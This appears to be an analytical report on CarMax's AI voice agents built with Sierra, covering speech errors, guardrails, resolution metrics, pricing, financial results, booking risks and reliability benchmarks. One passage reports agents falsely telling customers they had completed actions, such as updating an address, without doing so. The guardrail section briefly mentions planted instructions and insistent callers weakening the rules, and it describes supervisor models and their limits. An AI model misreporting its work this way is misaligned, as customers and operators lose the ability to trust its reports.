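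According to Sierra's account of building voice agents, it first made them stop very quickly when interrupted, then found in its call data that some of the interruptions were a television, a busy street or someone telling a dog to stop barking. Sierra says its software can now distinguish "wait no not that" from "okay yup" and from a remark to somebody else in the room, but doesn't say how often the software gets this wrong.

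*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Sierra and Princeton, found that the leading speech models failed at turn-taking in different ways. An OpenAI model reacted to nearly every cough, aside and backchannel (such as "mm-hm"), a Google model left nearly a third of the caller's turns unanswered, and an xAI model interrupted the caller in most turns. This suggests that it's hard to make an agent respond reliably without also making it interrupt callers or react to sounds it should ignore.

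### Accents, noise and misheard numbers

Callers with accents may get worse service. When Ray and colleagues had AI-generated voices call about retail orders, giving the voices a variety of accents lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 10 percentage points. The drop was 18 points for xAI's model but only one for Google's. Models have improved since then. The best score on the full benchmark rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, although that score covers all kinds of failure together.

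Accents and background noise seem to affect cascades more than speech-to-speech models. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, a French accent cut the share of tasks that cascades completed by 10 points on average but didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of speech-to-speech models. With coffee-shop noise added, the cascades lost 19 points and the speech-to-speech models lost no more than about five on average. Some cascades lost far less than others, so a company could reduce the problem by choosing its recognition model carefully and testing it with its own callers. CarMax has good reason to do this, since it has stores across the country and has hired Spanish-speaking staff for its call centers. It hasn't published any results by accent or language.

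A language model can use context to correct many misheard words. Sierra has seen speech recognition software transcribe a bank customer's "I want to check my balance" as "I want a chicken salad." Given the context that the call is to a bank, a language model can identify that request as unlikely. At CarMax, it could similarly identify "Honda sea RV" as a mistranscription of "Honda CR-V."

This doesn't work for a stock number, because any digit is as plausible as any other. In the freight test, the cascades got only 5% to 6% of all words wrong, but about 13% of the amounts. When the trucker corrected himself from eighteen thousand to eighteen thousand five hundred, the recognition software usually dropped the "five hundred," so the language model worked with the wrong price.

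The chance of an error also grows with the length of the number. If the software hears each digit correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it would mishear at least one digit of an eight-digit stock number about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸), or for about one caller in 13.

The agent can catch many of these mistakes by checking the number against the inventory. There are 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, and CarMax had about 61,000 cars ready for sale in February. If the stock numbers were spread evenly, a wrong number would match another car only about once in 1,600 tries. The search would usually find nothing, and the agent could ask again. But companies often number items in sequence, which makes a match with the wrong car more likely. The agent can guard against that by comparing the result with what the caller said, for example by noticing that he asked about a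 gray CR-V but the number belongs to a white pickup.

The agent can also read the number back, which takes a few seconds but lets the caller correct it. This depends on the agent pronouncing the number correctly, and Bogavelli and colleagues found that agents' speech errors were mostly in codes and other strings of letters and digits. Asking the caller to repeat or spell something may not help. The agents in the Sierra and Princeton tests had instructions to ask for letter-by-letter spelling and still got names and email addresses wrong. The caller can instead type the digits on the keypad.

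Noise can also drown out a short answer. Sierra gives the example of a caller who says "yes" to confirm a cancellation but keeps getting the same question because the agent can't hear the answer. After two failed attempts, it would be better to transfer the call.

### Limits on what the agent may say

An agent that hears everything correctly can still say something false or something the company doesn't want said. Sierra describes its four kinds of protection in *Defense in depth in the age of agents*. CarMax hasn't published its rules, so the CarMax examples here are invented.

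The agent bases its answers on content the company provides, such as help pages, product information and policies. At CarMax this could include the hours for each department and the ten-day return policy.

The agent also has rules written in plain English. Sierra's example is "never compare our products to a competitor's by name." CarMax might tell the agent never to estimate what a caller's car is worth, since the caller could treat a guess as an offer.

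Separate AI models, which Sierra calls supervisors, check the conversation as it happens. They can block a reply, rewrite it or steer the agent away from a subject. According to Sierra's *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents*, a supervisor can also escalate the conversation or end it when a correction would take too long or change the meaning too much.

Finally, ordinary code enforces fixed checks. For instance, the platform can withhold the tools that change an account until the customer has proved who they are, so the agent can't alter the account before then, even if a caller persuades it to try.

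When a customer speaks, a supervisor, which is also an AI model, screens the message, and the agent drafts an answer from the content and rules. Another supervisor then reviews the draft, and a fixed check scans it for sensitive data. Sierra acknowledges that every layer has weaknesses. Someone can plant instructions in the content, and an insistent caller's words can weaken the written rules' influence on the model. The supervisors share some of the agent's limitations, and the fixed checks catch only what a programmer anticipated.

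Checking replies also conflicts with speed. An agent saves time by speaking its first sentence while it is still writing the rest, but then a supervisor can't review the whole reply before the caller hears part of it. The platform can hold the reply until all of it passes, which lengthens the silence, or check one sentence at a time and risk having to correct something the caller has already heard. Sierra runs many tasks in parallel to save time but doesn't explain how it handles this problem on phone calls.

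The error most relevant to the CR-V call is answering without checking the inventory. Ray and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't. One told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address," without making any tool call. CarMax could prevent a similar mistake with a fixed check that blocks the agent from saying a car is available unless the inventory tool has returned a matching record during the call.

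Even rare errors will happen regularly at this scale. Sierra points out that if an agent makes something up once in 10,000 times, a large company will see it every day. CarMax hasn't published its call volume, but 40 calls a day at each of its 256 stores would total more than 10,000 a day.

None of these protections can correct an out-of-date inventory record. If a customer is buying the CR-V and the salesperson hasn't entered the sale yet, the agent will look up the car correctly, pass every check and tell the next caller that it is available. CarMax could have the agent offer callers a transfer to an associate who can check the lot before they make a long drive, but the associate would then have to take a call that the agent could have finished.

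## August to November 2026: full routing and the results CarMax reported

CarMax announced its work with Sierra on August 6, two to three months after the voice agents took their first calls. Barr had already told investors on June 17 that CarMax had added AI assistants to its website and customer experience centers, according to CarMax's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Quartz (2026) listed the rollout of an AI call agent that month among his early moves as chief executive.

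In June, Barr mentioned only the centers. On September 29 he said the technology also covered all inbound calls to the stores, and he listed this among CarMax's achievements "this quarter." The quarter ran from June through August, so if he meant that literally, CarMax reached full coverage sometime in those months. The August announcement didn't include the share of calls the agents were answering, so full coverage could have come before or after it. PYMNTS reported the change on October 6, about five months after the agents' first calls.

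### What the 100% covers

The 100% figure is the share of calls that an AI agent answers first. It would still be 100% if the agent asked each caller one question and then transferred the call to an associate. A phone menu can also answer every call first, so full coverage isn't an improvement in itself.

CarMax didn't say in August or September how many callers the agents transfer, but its executives clearly expect associates to keep taking calls. In the August announcement, Mohammad said the agents would free associates to guide customers through bigger decisions. Taylor said callers no longer needed to wait on hold. That may be true for someone asking about opening hours, but a caller who needs a person still has to wait if all the associates are busy.

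Calls to a store presumably include those for its service desk, although CarMax's announcement was about improving the "Inbound Sales Call Experience." The agents probably don't answer CarMax Auto Finance's loan-servicing lines, which neither Barr nor the announcement mentioned, but CarMax hasn't ruled that out.

### The claim that more calls are resolved

In August, CarMax said that call resolution had risen since the launch and that the rate of unresolved calls had fallen. It did not give rates, call volumes or definitions.

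The rise in resolved calls and the fall in unresolved calls may be the same change. If CarMax counts every call as either resolved or unresolved, a rise in the resolved share from 70% to 75% is also a fall in the unresolved share from 30% to 25%. They would be separate results only if CarMax had a third category, such as transferred calls whose outcome it doesn't know.

It is also unclear what CarMax compared the new rate with. The comparison could have been with the phone menu callers used before May. A rise was then almost certain if CarMax counts only calls that end without a transfer, because a menu that sorts calls can finish very few of them. Or CarMax could have compared the agents' later weeks with their first weeks. A rise would then mean the agents had improved since launch, but callers might still have been better off with the old menu.

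CarMax sold 14% more used cars that summer than a year earlier, which probably brought more calls and longer queues for associates. If so, even keeping the resolution rate steady would have been an achievement. But the company had been getting better at responding to phone inquiries since at least the spring of 2025, before it had voice agents.

CarMax may have better evidence than it has published. If it added stores gradually, there were weeks when some stores had the agent and others still had the menu. Comparing the two groups in the same week would remove most of the effects of season and rising sales, especially if CarMax had chosen the first stores at random.

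### The same 1,000 calls, counted seven ways

Suppose CarMax's agents take 1,000 calls in a week, with these invented outcomes:

- The agent answers 340 callers' questions. Sixty of them call back the following week because the answer was wrong or incomplete.
- Another 90 callers hang up on the agent, 50 of them within the first ten seconds.
- The agent transfers the other 570. Associates answer 460 of them, of whom 40 call back the following week. The remaining 110 hang up in the queue.

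None of the 200 people who hung up call again. The table gives seven ways to calculate a resolution rate for that week.

| What counts as resolved | Resolved calls | Calls counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent answers and the caller doesn't call back | 280 | 1,000 | 28% |
| The call ends without a transfer | 430 | 1,000 | 43% |
| The agent or an associate answers and the caller doesn't call back | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
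| The same, leaving out hang-ups in the first ten seconds | 700 | 950 | 74% |
| The agent or an associate answers | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| The caller doesn't call back | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| The agent answers or transfers the call, leaving out hang-ups in the first ten seconds | 910 | 950 | 96% |

A company could defend any of these figures, but some make the agent look much better than others. The 43% is the containment rate, and it includes 90 people who hung up on the agent. The 90% includes all 200 who hung up, some of whom may have bought a car elsewhere. The 96% counts a transfer as a success even if the caller then gives up in the queue.

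The 70% is probably closest to what callers themselves would report, though it misses anyone who got a wrong answer and never called back.

Repeat calls can also inflate a resolution rate. If the agent gives a caller the wrong closing time, and he calls again and gets the right one, a company that counts every answered call as resolved would record two successes for one question.

The rate can also rise without any change in the agent. If CarMax put more associates on the phones, and 50 of the 110 people who hung up in the queue got help instead, the 70% would become 75%, but the first two rates in the table would stay the same. So even a clear rise in resolution couldn't be credited to the software unless CarMax also showed which calls had improved.

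### Paying by the outcome

These definitions can affect what a company pays as well as what it reports. Sierra has promoted outcome-based pricing, in which a client pays when the agent achieves an agreed result, such as resolving a conversation or persuading a customer not to cancel. The client usually pays nothing for an unresolved conversation.

Suppose Sierra charges $1 for each resolved call, also an invented figure. If an associate earns $15 an hour, the lowest rate CarMax advertised for its centers in 2020, and takes 12 calls an hour, each call costs $1.25 in wages. CarMax therefore pays $575 in wages for the 460 calls that associates answer in the example, in addition to Sierra's fee for resolved calls.

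| What the client pays for | Sierra's fee | Fee plus wages |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers and the caller doesn't call back | $280 | $855 |
| The call ends without a transfer | $430 | $1,005 |
| The agent answers or transfers the call | $910 | $1,485 |

If associates answered all 1,000 calls, their wages would total $1,250. The client would therefore save money under the first two definitions and lose money under the third, even though the agent and callers are the same in each case. This comparison leaves out benefits, time between calls and any extra car sales, so it isn't an estimate of what CarMax saves.

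The definition also affects Sierra's incentives in building the agent. If a client pays for every call that ends without a transfer, Sierra earns as much when a caller hangs up in annoyance as when the caller gets an answer, and it earns nothing when the agent promptly transfers someone who wants to return a car. If the client also pays full price for transfers, Sierra has little reason to make the agent answer harder questions.

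A contract can reduce these problems by setting a lower price for transfers, or by charging for an answer only if the caller doesn't call back within a week. The terms for transfers probably matter more to CarMax than to a company whose agent mostly handles refunds, because directing callers to the right person is a large part of the CarMax agent's job.

CarMax's terms with Sierra aren't public, and the August announcement didn't mention price. CarMax may not pay Sierra by outcome. If it does, the contract may define a resolved call differently than the announcement does.

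### A much better quarter

CarMax's results improved sharply in the agents' first full quarter, June through August 2026. Revenue rose 19% from a year earlier to $7.9 billion, and earnings per share rose 81%, from 64 cents to $1.16. Used-car sales at stores open long enough to compare with the previous year rose 13%, while Barr said sales across the wider industry were roughly flat.

Part of the 13% increase in comparable sales was a recovery from a 6.3% fall in the same quarter of 2025. Comparable sales were only about 6% higher than two years earlier (0.937 × 1.13 = 1.06).

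On CarMax's September earnings call, Mayor-Mora gave investors a rough breakdown of the 13%. He attributed about half of it to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had begun enforcing its guidelines that dealers include their fees in advertised prices. CarMax already advertised this way, so its cars looked cheaper by comparison once its competitors complied. Barr said that the share of CarMax's cars rated "great deals" on the listings site Cars.com had more than doubled in a year.

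Barr said dealers began to comply around May, which is also when the voice agents went live. A comparison of CarMax's sales before and after May would therefore reflect both changes.

Mayor-Mora attributed the other half to four things CarMax controls directly: savings in the cost of sales, lower profit per car, better pricing algorithms and improvements to the customer experience. The last group includes the voice agents and a redesigned web page for each car. If the four contributed equally, the customer experience changes would account for about 1.6 of the 13 percentage points. Their actual share was probably smaller, because Mayor-Mora said more competitive pricing was the main support for sales. The Reuters report *CarMax’s quarterly profit, revenue rise as pricing boosts used-car sales* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) also linked the rebound to pricing.

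Barr's one claim about sales that covers the agents was that the quarter's improvements to the customer experience had "supported sales conversion," meaning that more potential customers went on to buy. He gave no figure and didn't separate the effect of the phone agents from that of the new web pages.

Mayor-Mora said website traffic had fallen by a couple of percentage points, while the number of engaged customers and the share of them who bought had risen. Barr gave much of the credit to the marketing team for attracting better prospects. Lower prices would also make shoppers more likely to buy.

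The agents could still have sold some cars. A shopper who quickly learns that a car is on the lot may drive over to see it instead of calling another dealer. CarMax sold about 200,000 used cars to consumers in the summer of 2025. An extra 1% would be 2,000 cars, or about eight per store over three months, and at $2,105 of gross profit each, they would bring in about $4.2 million. That might be well worth what CarMax pays Sierra, but nobody could detect it in the quarterly results when sales rose 13% and several other things changed.

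### Where the extra profit came from

Earnings grew faster than sales, and CarMax explained most of the difference without mentioning its AI voice agents. The table gives the main changes from the same quarter of 2025. Some amounts are calculated from the percentages CarMax reported.

| Item | Change | Main reasons CarMax gave |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on used cars | up about $35 million | More cars sold, at $111 less profit per car |
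| Other gross profit | up $46 million | Protection plans and lower service costs |
| CarMax Auto Finance income | up about $33 million | A smaller provision for loan losses, and a gain on selling loan assets |
| Other income | up $15 million | Mostly unrealized gains on investments |
| Selling, general and administrative expenses | up about $28 million | Higher incentive pay and share-based pay |

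The protection plans are optional cover for repairs after the sale. CarMax had redesigned them to offer cheaper options and added a product for wheel, tire and dent damage. *CarMax Now Makes $111 Less on Each Car and $116 More* (Matthews, 2026) compares the $111 in margin that CarMax gave up on each car with the extra $116 it earned on service plans and its service operation. CarMax therefore earned about $5 more per sale, and it sold many more cars.

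Reconditioning, the work of repairing and cleaning a used car before sale, also became cheaper. Barr said CarMax had used those savings to lower its prices.

Savings from the voice agents would mostly appear in selling, general and administrative expenses. These rose 4.6% to $629 million, mainly because of larger bonuses after a better quarter. Mayor-Mora said that without the change in corporate incentive pay, compensation and benefits would have fallen by more than $14 million, mainly because of lower field and corporate payroll.

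Some of that decrease could have come from the AI agents, if CarMax needed fewer people to answer calls. But CarMax had laid off about 350 call-center employees in October 2025, which would reduce the payroll compared with summer 2025 even if the agents saved nothing. The layoffs also affected the previous quarter's comparison, and in June Mayor-Mora credited much of that quarter's saving to cost cuts in the centers.

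### The September job cut

CarMax cut more jobs in September 2026, this time laying off about 145 corporate employees, about 60 of them in the Richmond area, according to WTVR's *CarMax cuts about 60 Richmond-area jobs* (2026), published on September 18.

The cut almost certainly came too late to affect the strong second-quarter results, although *CarMax rebounds in Q2 while installing 2 new execs* (Zulovich, 2026) places a workforce reduction of almost 150 employees in that quarter. The quarter ended on August 31. On the September 29 call, Mayor-Mora said that CarMax had "recently" taken further steps to streamline its corporate costs and expected about $6 million in severance expense in the third quarter. The timing and the kind of job both match the layoffs WTVR reported.

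He gave cost as the reason, as the new steps were part of the $200 million savings plan. IBTimes UK's *CarMax Cuts 145 More Jobs as New CEO Pushes for 'Leaner' Workforce* (2026) connects the layoffs to Barr's wish for a smaller workforce. One of the four parts of his strategy is to "run lean."

The voice agents answer calls to stores and customer experience centers, so they don't do the work of most people in a corporate office. The severance also suggests that the 145 people didn't have phone jobs. If the whole $6 million went to them, they would get an average of about $41,000 each, more than the roughly $31,000 a full-time call-center assistant would earn in a year at $15 an hour.

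Other AI tools may have reduced the need for some corporate staff, but CarMax didn't mention them in its stated reason for the layoffs. The layoffs covered only about 0.5% of its roughly 28,000 employees, and a company could make a cut of that size to save money without any new technology.

If the agents reduce CarMax's need for staff, the first signs would probably appear in the centers, possibly without layoffs. CarMax could leave jobs unfilled when people quit, or handle more calls with the same number of people. The number of sales associates in the centers, which CarMax put at 879 in February 2026, would therefore be a better guide than its total job cuts, especially alongside the number of calls those associates take.

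### The November 3 strategic update

CarMax scheduled a virtual strategic update for November 3 to explain its plans in more detail. Barr had told investors in June that the update would include things "that you can hold us accountable to," and in September CarMax promised it would include key initiatives and milestones. It isn't clear whether the company gave any new information about the voice agents at the update.

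By then CarMax had reorganized some of the work around the voice agents. In August, Jeff Campbell, a longtime CarMax manager, took charge of a new group that combines the strategy, data science, AI and pricing teams. Elizabeth Dirgins was due to arrive from Volkswagen Financial Services on October 5 as chief digital and customer officer, responsible for the customer's experience from first contact to the sale. Mohammad, the technology chief, had spoken about the voice agents in August. CarMax didn't say which of the three would decide how readily an agent should transfer a caller, a choice that affects payroll, sales and wait times.

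## The planned next step: booking appraisals, store visits and test drives

CarMax wants the agents to make appointments as well as answer questions and transfer callers. In August, the company said it was working on "appointment management" and gave appraisals, browsing and test drives as examples. This presumably includes changing and canceling appointments.

CarMax hasn't announced that booking is live. PYMNTS wrote on October 6 that CarMax was extending the agents to handle it. StockStory's *KMX Q3 Deep Dive* (2026), a summary of the September earnings call, covers the voice agents but doesn't mention booking. CarMax could be testing it at a few stores without having said so.

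CarMax's website already takes appointments, so the voice agent can use the existing calendar once CarMax gives it a safe way to read and change bookings.

### Why the appointments matter

Appraisals bring in cars for CarMax to resell. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, CarMax bought about 208,000 cars from consumers, more than half of them through online appraisals, according to AllMind's transcript of the December earnings call. That was more than the 169,557 used cars WardsAuto reported it sold at retail that quarter. CarMax can sell the cars it doesn't want on its lots to dealers at auction.

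CarMax had about 250 stores at the time, so 208,000 cars works out to about nine per store per day. Sellers who get an online appraisal generally still have to bring the car in so that CarMax can check it before paying.

In the quarter that ended in May 2026, CarMax made an average gross profit of $2,177 on each used car it sold at retail and $1,046 on each one it sold wholesale, according to Dealership Guy's *CarMax grows revenue and unit sales signaling intensifying competition in used cars*. If a seller gives up on booking an appraisal and goes to another dealer, CarMax loses roughly the retail or wholesale profit on that car, or less if it can buy a similar one elsewhere.

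Someone who books a test drive has usually picked out a car. CarMax doesn't publish the share of test drives that end in a sale. If that share were one in four, each lost test drive would cost about $526 in gross profit, a quarter of the more recent $2,105 average.

On the December call, David McCreight, then interim chief executive, said CarMax's digital channels were good at giving customers information and now needed to concentrate on making sales. Booking also fits that change, because a caller with an appointment is more likely to come and see a car than one who has only been told it is available.

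If CarMax judged the agent by how many appointments it booked, the agent might push appointments on callers who only wanted to know a car's mileage. Many of those callers wouldn't turn up, and associates would have prepared cars unnecessarily. The number of callers who keep their appointments would be a better measure.

### Booking a test drive

A booking mistake can do more harm than a wrong answer about store hours. If the agent tells a caller that the showroom closes at 9 p.m. on Sunday when it closes at 7, the caller may make a wasted trip and CarMax may lose a sale. But the mistake affects only that caller, who could have caught it by checking the website, and it leaves no error in CarMax's records.

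Suppose a woman calls on a Thursday evening, wanting to test-drive a blue 2022 Subaru Outback on Saturday morning. CarMax hasn't described how its booking will work, so the steps here are the ones any such system would need.

The agent first has to identify the caller. Her number may match a customer record, but she may be using her husband's phone. If the agent attaches the appointment to the wrong record, the salesperson prepares for the wrong customer and the reminder goes to someone else, which could reveal her Saturday plans to a stranger. Calls about opening hours don't carry this risk because the caller doesn't have to identify himself.

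The agent then has to identify the car. If the store has two blue Outbacks and the agent picks the wrong one, an associate gets the wrong car ready. If the right one is still on the lot, the caller may lose only ten minutes, so this is a smaller mistake than giving her the wrong closing time. If it has gone to another customer in the meantime, the caller has made the trip for nothing and the store has wasted an associate's time.

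Next, the agent checks that the car is at that store and that nobody has reserved it. CarMax's website also shows cars at other stores. If this one is 200 miles away, CarMax must ship it before she can have a Saturday appointment. If the agent misses this, she wastes a trip like the man who arrived after closing time. He can come back the next day, but she may have to wait days for the car.

Even a correct availability check can be out of date by Saturday. CarMax sells about 3.4% of its stock a day, so an average car has about a 7% chance of selling within two days, and the chance is probably higher for a car that people are calling about. The agent can prevent this by putting the Outback on hold. But if it holds the wrong car, or nobody removes the hold, other customers can't buy that car, and the agent will tell everyone who calls about it that it isn't available.

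The agent checks the calendar for open appointment slots. A customer who says "next Saturday" on a Thursday may mean two days away or nine. Someone who calls the national number may also be in a different time zone from the store. If the agent books two customers with the same salesperson for the same time, one of them has to wait.

The agent should then read the whole booking back: "That's the blue 2022 Outback at our West Broad store, this Saturday the 12th at 10:30 in the morning. Is that right?" This is the easiest point to fix anything the agent misheard, because a correction takes only a few seconds. But the customer can only correct details she knows, such as the day. She can't tell if the agent has opened somebody else's record or if the car is at another store.

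Unlike an answer about opening hours, a booking also has to be recorded in the calendar. If the request fails and the agent still says "You're all set," the caller will arrive without an appointment. If the calendar is slow and the agent sends the request again, it may create a duplicate appointment that takes a slot from another customer. Programmers can prevent duplicates by giving each booking its own code, so that the calendar ignores repeated requests. They can also block the agent from confirming a booking until the calendar has returned a confirmation number.

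On Friday she calls from her office to move the test drive to Sunday. The agent has to find the appointment from an unfamiliar number, check that the new time is open and extend the hold on the car. If it cancels Saturday first and another customer then takes the Sunday slot, she has no appointment. If it books Sunday but doesn't cancel Saturday, an associate gets the car ready a day early, and the store may record her as a no-show. If it moves the appointment but doesn't extend the hold, someone else could buy the Outback on Saturday night.

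Small error rates add up over a call like this. If the agent gets each of the six steps before the Friday change right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 89% of its bookings will be right (0.98⁶). The same agent would get a one-step question about opening hours wrong only 2% of the time. Reading the booking back should catch some errors, so the true figure for bookings could be higher.

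CarMax could have the agent book browsing visits and appraisals first, and keep transferring callers who want test drives. A browsing visit doesn't depend on any particular car, so the agent can skip two of the steps where a mistake is most likely to waste a trip. An appraisal is also easier to book than a test drive, because the customer brings the car and an employee will look at it anyway.

### How researchers test for reliability

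Researchers at Sierra developed a well-known test of this kind of work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In it, an AI agent deals by text with a customer played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records.

The tasks come from an online store and an airline. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task gives the simulated customer an identity and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and gives the agent rules about what it may do. After the conversation, the testers compare the database with the state it should be in, so an agent that books the wrong flight fails even if it was polite. In the Outback example, testers using this method would check that the calendar had exactly one appointment, for the right car and time.

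A language model can handle the same request correctly once and wrongly the next time, so one success is weak evidence of reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

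If that agent booked eight test drives at one store for a Saturday, there would be a better than even chance that at least one was wrong. The table shows how reliable each attempt has to be to avoid this.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the 90% agent would score more than 99.99%. The measure suits a programmer who can run the software eight times and keep the version that works. The woman with the Outback gets one booking, so CarMax would learn very little about her chances from pass@k.

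### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the online-store tasks. These results are too old to show how well current agents perform.

Newer models do much better but are still inconsistent on difficult tasks. *E-Bench* (2026), published in July, tested 11 models on multi-step work in real products, where the agent had to make exactly the right changes and got no partial credit. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 74% of attempts. It completed 88% of the tasks at least once in three tries, but only 59% all three times. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83% and 58%. The tasks differ from those in τ-bench and are probably harder, so the scores don't measure progress since 2024. Models have also improved since July.

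The results also show that the simple formula underestimates consistency when some tasks are harder than others. If Kimi-K3 had a 74% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 40% of them (0.738³). The actual figure was 59%, because it could do some tasks reliably and failed others every time. The 43% for the agent above is therefore a worst case if its 90% is an average over easy and hard tasks. For example, an agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth averages 90%, and its pass^8 is also 90%.

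CarMax would much rather have that second agent. If the agent always failed when a caller wanted to move an appointment for a car on hold, CarMax could discover this in testing and transfer those calls to an associate. CarMax couldn't do this with random failures. In *E-Bench*, Kimi-K3's result changed from one attempt to the next on about 29% of the tasks.

### The gap between text and voice

τ²-bench, a later version of Sierra's test, also gives the simulated customer tools to use. It includes phone company tasks in which the customer might have to change a setting while the agent gives instructions. Ray and colleagues then made a spoken version with 278 tasks, which let them compare text and voice on the same work.

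GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Three voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31% and 51% when callers had clear American voices and there was no background noise. Their scores fell to between 26% and 38% when callers had varied accents, noisy surroundings and a habit of interrupting. By April 2026, the best voice score had reached 67%, which narrowed the gap with GPT-5's text score from 47 percentage points to 18. Newer text models may well score above 85%, however.

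Speech explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 was allowed to reason before it replied, and customers mind waiting less in a text chat than on a silent call. With clear audio, the voice models came close to text models that didn't reason first. CarMax could let its agent take longer over the few steps that matter most. A caller will probably accept an extra three seconds before hearing "you're booked" if the agent says it's checking.

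*DuplexWorld*, a test published in August 2026, covers more kinds of spoken conversation, with 156 scenarios and 3,825 scored conversations. It describes current voice agents as "far more capable" than the ones in earlier tests, and gives this as one reason for creating a new test. So 67% is probably too low for the best agents now.

The 67% score is also a poor estimate of how well CarMax's agent would book appointments. The test gives general models a wide range of tasks, some combining a return, an exchange and a change of address in one call. CarMax needs its agent to do only a few things well, and it can tune the agent for those and add ordinary code that rejects impossible bookings. Still, an agent would have to score far above 67% before a store could stop checking the appointments it books.

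### What a simulated caller can't show

The simulated callers in the spoken test are fairly realistic. They have seven voices, say "um," cough, and tell someone else in the room to hold on. The software also adds the sounds of barking dogs and ringing phones, and reduces the audio to telephone quality.

But the simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's words instead of listening to them, so that its own hearing mistakes don't affect the score. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means a caller in the test can't mistake "ten-fifteen" for "ten-fifty." A real customer who made that mistake would arrive 35 minutes late for an appointment that the test had counted as correct.

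The simulation also causes some failures. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed conversations and blamed the agent for 79% to 90% of the failures, so the agents' true scores were probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

The test is also easier than real calls because its tools work. The original τ-bench repeats its tasks but doesn't deliberately make tools fail or disturb the inputs, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which adds tests of both. An agent could do well on τ-bench and still book the Outback twice if CarMax's calendar took too long to respond.

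In a simulation, the database is also always right, whereas an Outback listed at a real store may be in a repair bay or already sold. The test ends with the call, so it can't measure whether the customer came to the store, found the car ready or bought it.

CarMax could measure those things by randomly sending half of the callers who want a test drive to the AI agent and half to an associate, then comparing how many in each group arrive and find the right car waiting. A difference in sales would take longer to detect, but stores would notice missing cars and duplicate appointments within days.

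### Barr's argument about the sale

Barr doesn't expect AI to take over the sale easily. According to PYMNTS, he argues that each used car is unique and that buyers want to see, touch and drive it before they pay.

Software can buy a new vacuum cleaner by reading the reviews, finding the lowest price and placing an order, because every new unit of the same model is identical. But two used 2021 CR-Vs with the same mileage may differ because one owner smoked or scraped the bumper. Reviews of the model don't cover a particular car's condition, so the buyer has a reason to go and check it.

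CarMax has some survey evidence for this. In its poll of 1,000 American teenagers, 86% said that seeing and test-driving a car matters before buying it, according to Stock Titan's *CarMax Survey* (2026). But buyers' actual behavior is better evidence, because most teenagers have never bought a car, and people who think a test drive matters may still skip it for a good price or a quick delivery.

Many of them buy without a test drive. Carvana's customers generally don't drive the car until they have bought it, and its quarterly revenue was already close to the $5.8 billion that WardsAuto reported for CarMax in the quarter ending in November 2025. Each of Carvana's cars is unique, as CarMax's are. Carvana deals with this by publishing photos and details of each car and letting buyers return it within seven days, which gives them much longer to try it than a test drive would.

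People can therefore buy a car without a visit even though each one is unique. They depend more on the seller's description and return policy, and some will always prefer to see the car themselves. Barr is probably right about those customers, but he also has a commercial reason to emphasize them. McCreight told investors that CarMax has stores near 85% of the US population. Those stores give it a large advantage over an online seller if people insist on seeing a car, but otherwise they are a large expense.

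People buy used cars through Carvana's website, though this doesn't show that they would let AI buy one for them. A shopping agent (AI software that searches and buys on a customer's behalf) could in principle fill in the same forms that customers do. Customers would probably still want to approve the choice, because CarMax's average used car sold for $26,383 that quarter and returning the wrong car is much more trouble than returning a small appliance.

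Shopping agents may be more useful for unique goods in the earlier stages of a purchase. CarMax's ChatGPT app offers more than 45,000 cars, each with its own price, mileage and history. Nobody can compare them all, but software can narrow them down to three worth a drive. Barr's argument is about the final transaction, so it doesn't rule out AI doing most of the work of choosing a car, arranging the visit and preparing the loan application.

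Shopping agents could also make bookings harder for CarMax to manage. An agent can reserve test drives at five dealers as easily as at one, and the customer may go to only the first. If CarMax held a car for every such booking, it would keep cars from other customers who were ready to buy. It might then need to limit how long a hold lasts or ask for a deposit.

The value of the booking project depends partly on whether Barr is right. If most buyers keep insisting on a test drive, an agent that reliably books one brings CarMax closer to a sale. If more buyers become comfortable buying a car unseen, a growing share of the visits it books will be from people who want to sell a car.

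## What other companies found when AI answered their customers

CarMax hasn't published enough to show whether its voice agents give callers better service. Several other companies have used AI to answer customers, and a few have let researchers measure the results. None of them is in quite the same position as CarMax.

### Carvana

The business most similar to CarMax is its online rival, Carvana. Carvana's AI agent, Sebastian, guides customers through buying and selling and can take some actions for them. A second system, CARE, transcribes and reviews millions of conversations a month. Carvana previously checked only a sample.

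Carvana's inbound calls per sale fell by more than 45% in two years, according to Microsoft's *Carvana builds efficient, seamless customer experience with agent on Azure* (2025). Tacarra Brown, who helps run customer experience at Carvana, credited the improvements to Sebastian. But Microsoft supplies the cloud software behind CARE and published the story to sell more of it, so it had little reason to look for other causes.

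Clearer web pages or quicker paperwork would also reduce calls. Some customers may have switched from calling to texting, which can still take up an employee's time. Calls per sale also fall when sales grow faster than calls. If Carvana started with 1,000 calls and 100 sales, it could go from 10 calls per sale to 5.5 by getting 550 calls for the same 100 sales, or by selling 182 cars with the same 1,000 calls. Carvana was growing quickly, so higher sales could easily account for some of the 45% drop.

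Carvana's figure also counts calls that customers didn't make. CarMax's voice agents only start once somebody has called, and people may call more if the agents answer quickly. Skye, the assistant on CarMax's website, is more likely to produce a result like Carvana's.

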